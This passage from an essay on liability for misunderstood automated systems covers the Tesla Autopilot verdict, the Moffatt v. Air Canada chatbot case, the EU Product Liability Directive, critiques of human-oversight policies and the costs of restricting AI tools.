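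Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash and that its manual and on-screen prompts were adequate warnings. Judge Beth Bloom sent the case to a jury in 2025. She let the claim about warnings proceed partly because drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen, as Stempel (2025) reported for Reuters. That August, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

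The plaintiffs criticized the design for lacking three features: a block on using Autopilot in that area, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. All three would have worked even if McGee had never read the manual.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which several business groups filed in support of Tesla, replies that these features were not standard in 2019. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for phantom threats and cause rear-end collisions. It also notes that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the driver-assistance features. This is a strong argument for giving him most of the blame, as the jury did. The brief's claim that companies need not warn of obvious risks is less convincing here. Everyone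 knows that looking for a phone while driving is dangerous, but whether Autopilot will stop for a parked car is much less obvious.

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July Florida's attorney general asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The appeal still appears to be pending. In a separate case, another federal appeals court undid a class action accusing Tesla of misleading consumers about self-driving (Law360, *Transpo Tracker*).

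California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled in December 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and Tesla stopped using it in marketing in the state, according to the department's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a standalone product in the US and Canada in January 2026.

NHTSA is now investigating Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that drivers also have to supervise. Claims Journal's *US Ends Probe into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, the system failed to detect conditions that impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Understanding the manual would not have given those drivers more time to react.

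### Who answers for a misunderstanding

When a user misunderstands a system, the organisation that deployed it may have to pay. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, involved a chatbot's advice to Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but its reply linked to a page stating that Air Canada gave no reduction after travel.

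Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is a warning to deployers who expect customers to double-check what an official chatbot tells them.

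Professionals can expect less sympathy from courts, which have sanctioned lawyers for filing AI-invented citations. Blanchard and colleagues note that the courts treated these filings as failures of professional verification, not as excusable errors by a tool.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires.

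Instructions and warnings count in this assessment, but according to the directive's recitals, they cannot by themselves make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Under the recitals, foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. This would apply to many of the drivers in NHTSA's files if they had crashed in Europe with a product covered by the new rules.

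Suppose a hospital buys the head-scan software in 2027 and a radiologist accepts a false "no bleed" on a scan with streaks. If the software was defective, her mistake does not reduce what its manufacturer owes the patient, although national law may let the manufacturer recover some of that money from the hospital. A patient's own carelessness can reduce the compensation. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies to such software, a court could also presume that the software was defective if it breached a requirement of that article meant to prevent that kind of harm.

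The directive covers death, injury, some property damage and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A claimant whose benefits an office wrongly refused, or a passenger in Moffatt's position, would therefore have to rely on other law.

### Overseers as scapegoats

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules on oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies that call for people to supervise the algorithms governments use, and he cites evidence that people are bad at this task. If so, the policies don't provide the protection they promise, but they make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm, because a human is supposedly in control. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that human.

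The reviewer in the benefits office is in this position. She needs ten hours a week to check 200 drafts properly. If her manager gives her three hours, she will approve most of them unread, and her name will be on every wrong refusal. Her signature makes the process look safer and the office look less responsible for mistakes, but it changes few decisions.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve these justifications. He is right that the burden of proof belongs with the institution. His argument is weaker against oversight that people have tested and found effective. It also doesn't show that removing the human would help, since the algorithm's errors would then reach claimants without any human review.

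### What restrictions cost

Heavily restricting systems because users understand so little about them takes useful help away from people, including those who could have handled it. In the SNAP study, caseworkers got 38% of the relevant questions right without the chatbot, 73% with a right suggestion and about 20% with a wrong one. If the chatbot were right on only 60% of questions about medical deductions, caseworkers who saw its suggestions would get about 52% right (0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 20%). Blocking those questions would reduce this to 38%, and would improve accuracy only if the chatbot were right less than about a third of the time. This calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful, so it doesn't settle what to do where a wrong answer could kill someone.

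Deployers may also know their own setting better than the provider does. A children's hospital could test the head-scan software on a thousand of its own scans and find that it works well. A permanent block would then deprive its patients of a good tool. The provider can let the hospital's safety officer, but not individual doctors, lift the block after submitting test results. Tesla's optional setting shows the danger of letting people lift a restriction meant to guard against their own lapses.

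The best argument for a legal duty to enable understanding is that it can push providers to improve the product. A provider that has to show that radiologists can recognise when its software wrongly reports "no bleed" may find it cheaper to stop the software from doing so than to train thousands of people. The duty works this way only if authorities ask for test results and treat failures as a reason to redesign the product. If they accept a well-written manual instead, the provider has little reason to change the software, and the hospital can still blame the radiologist.
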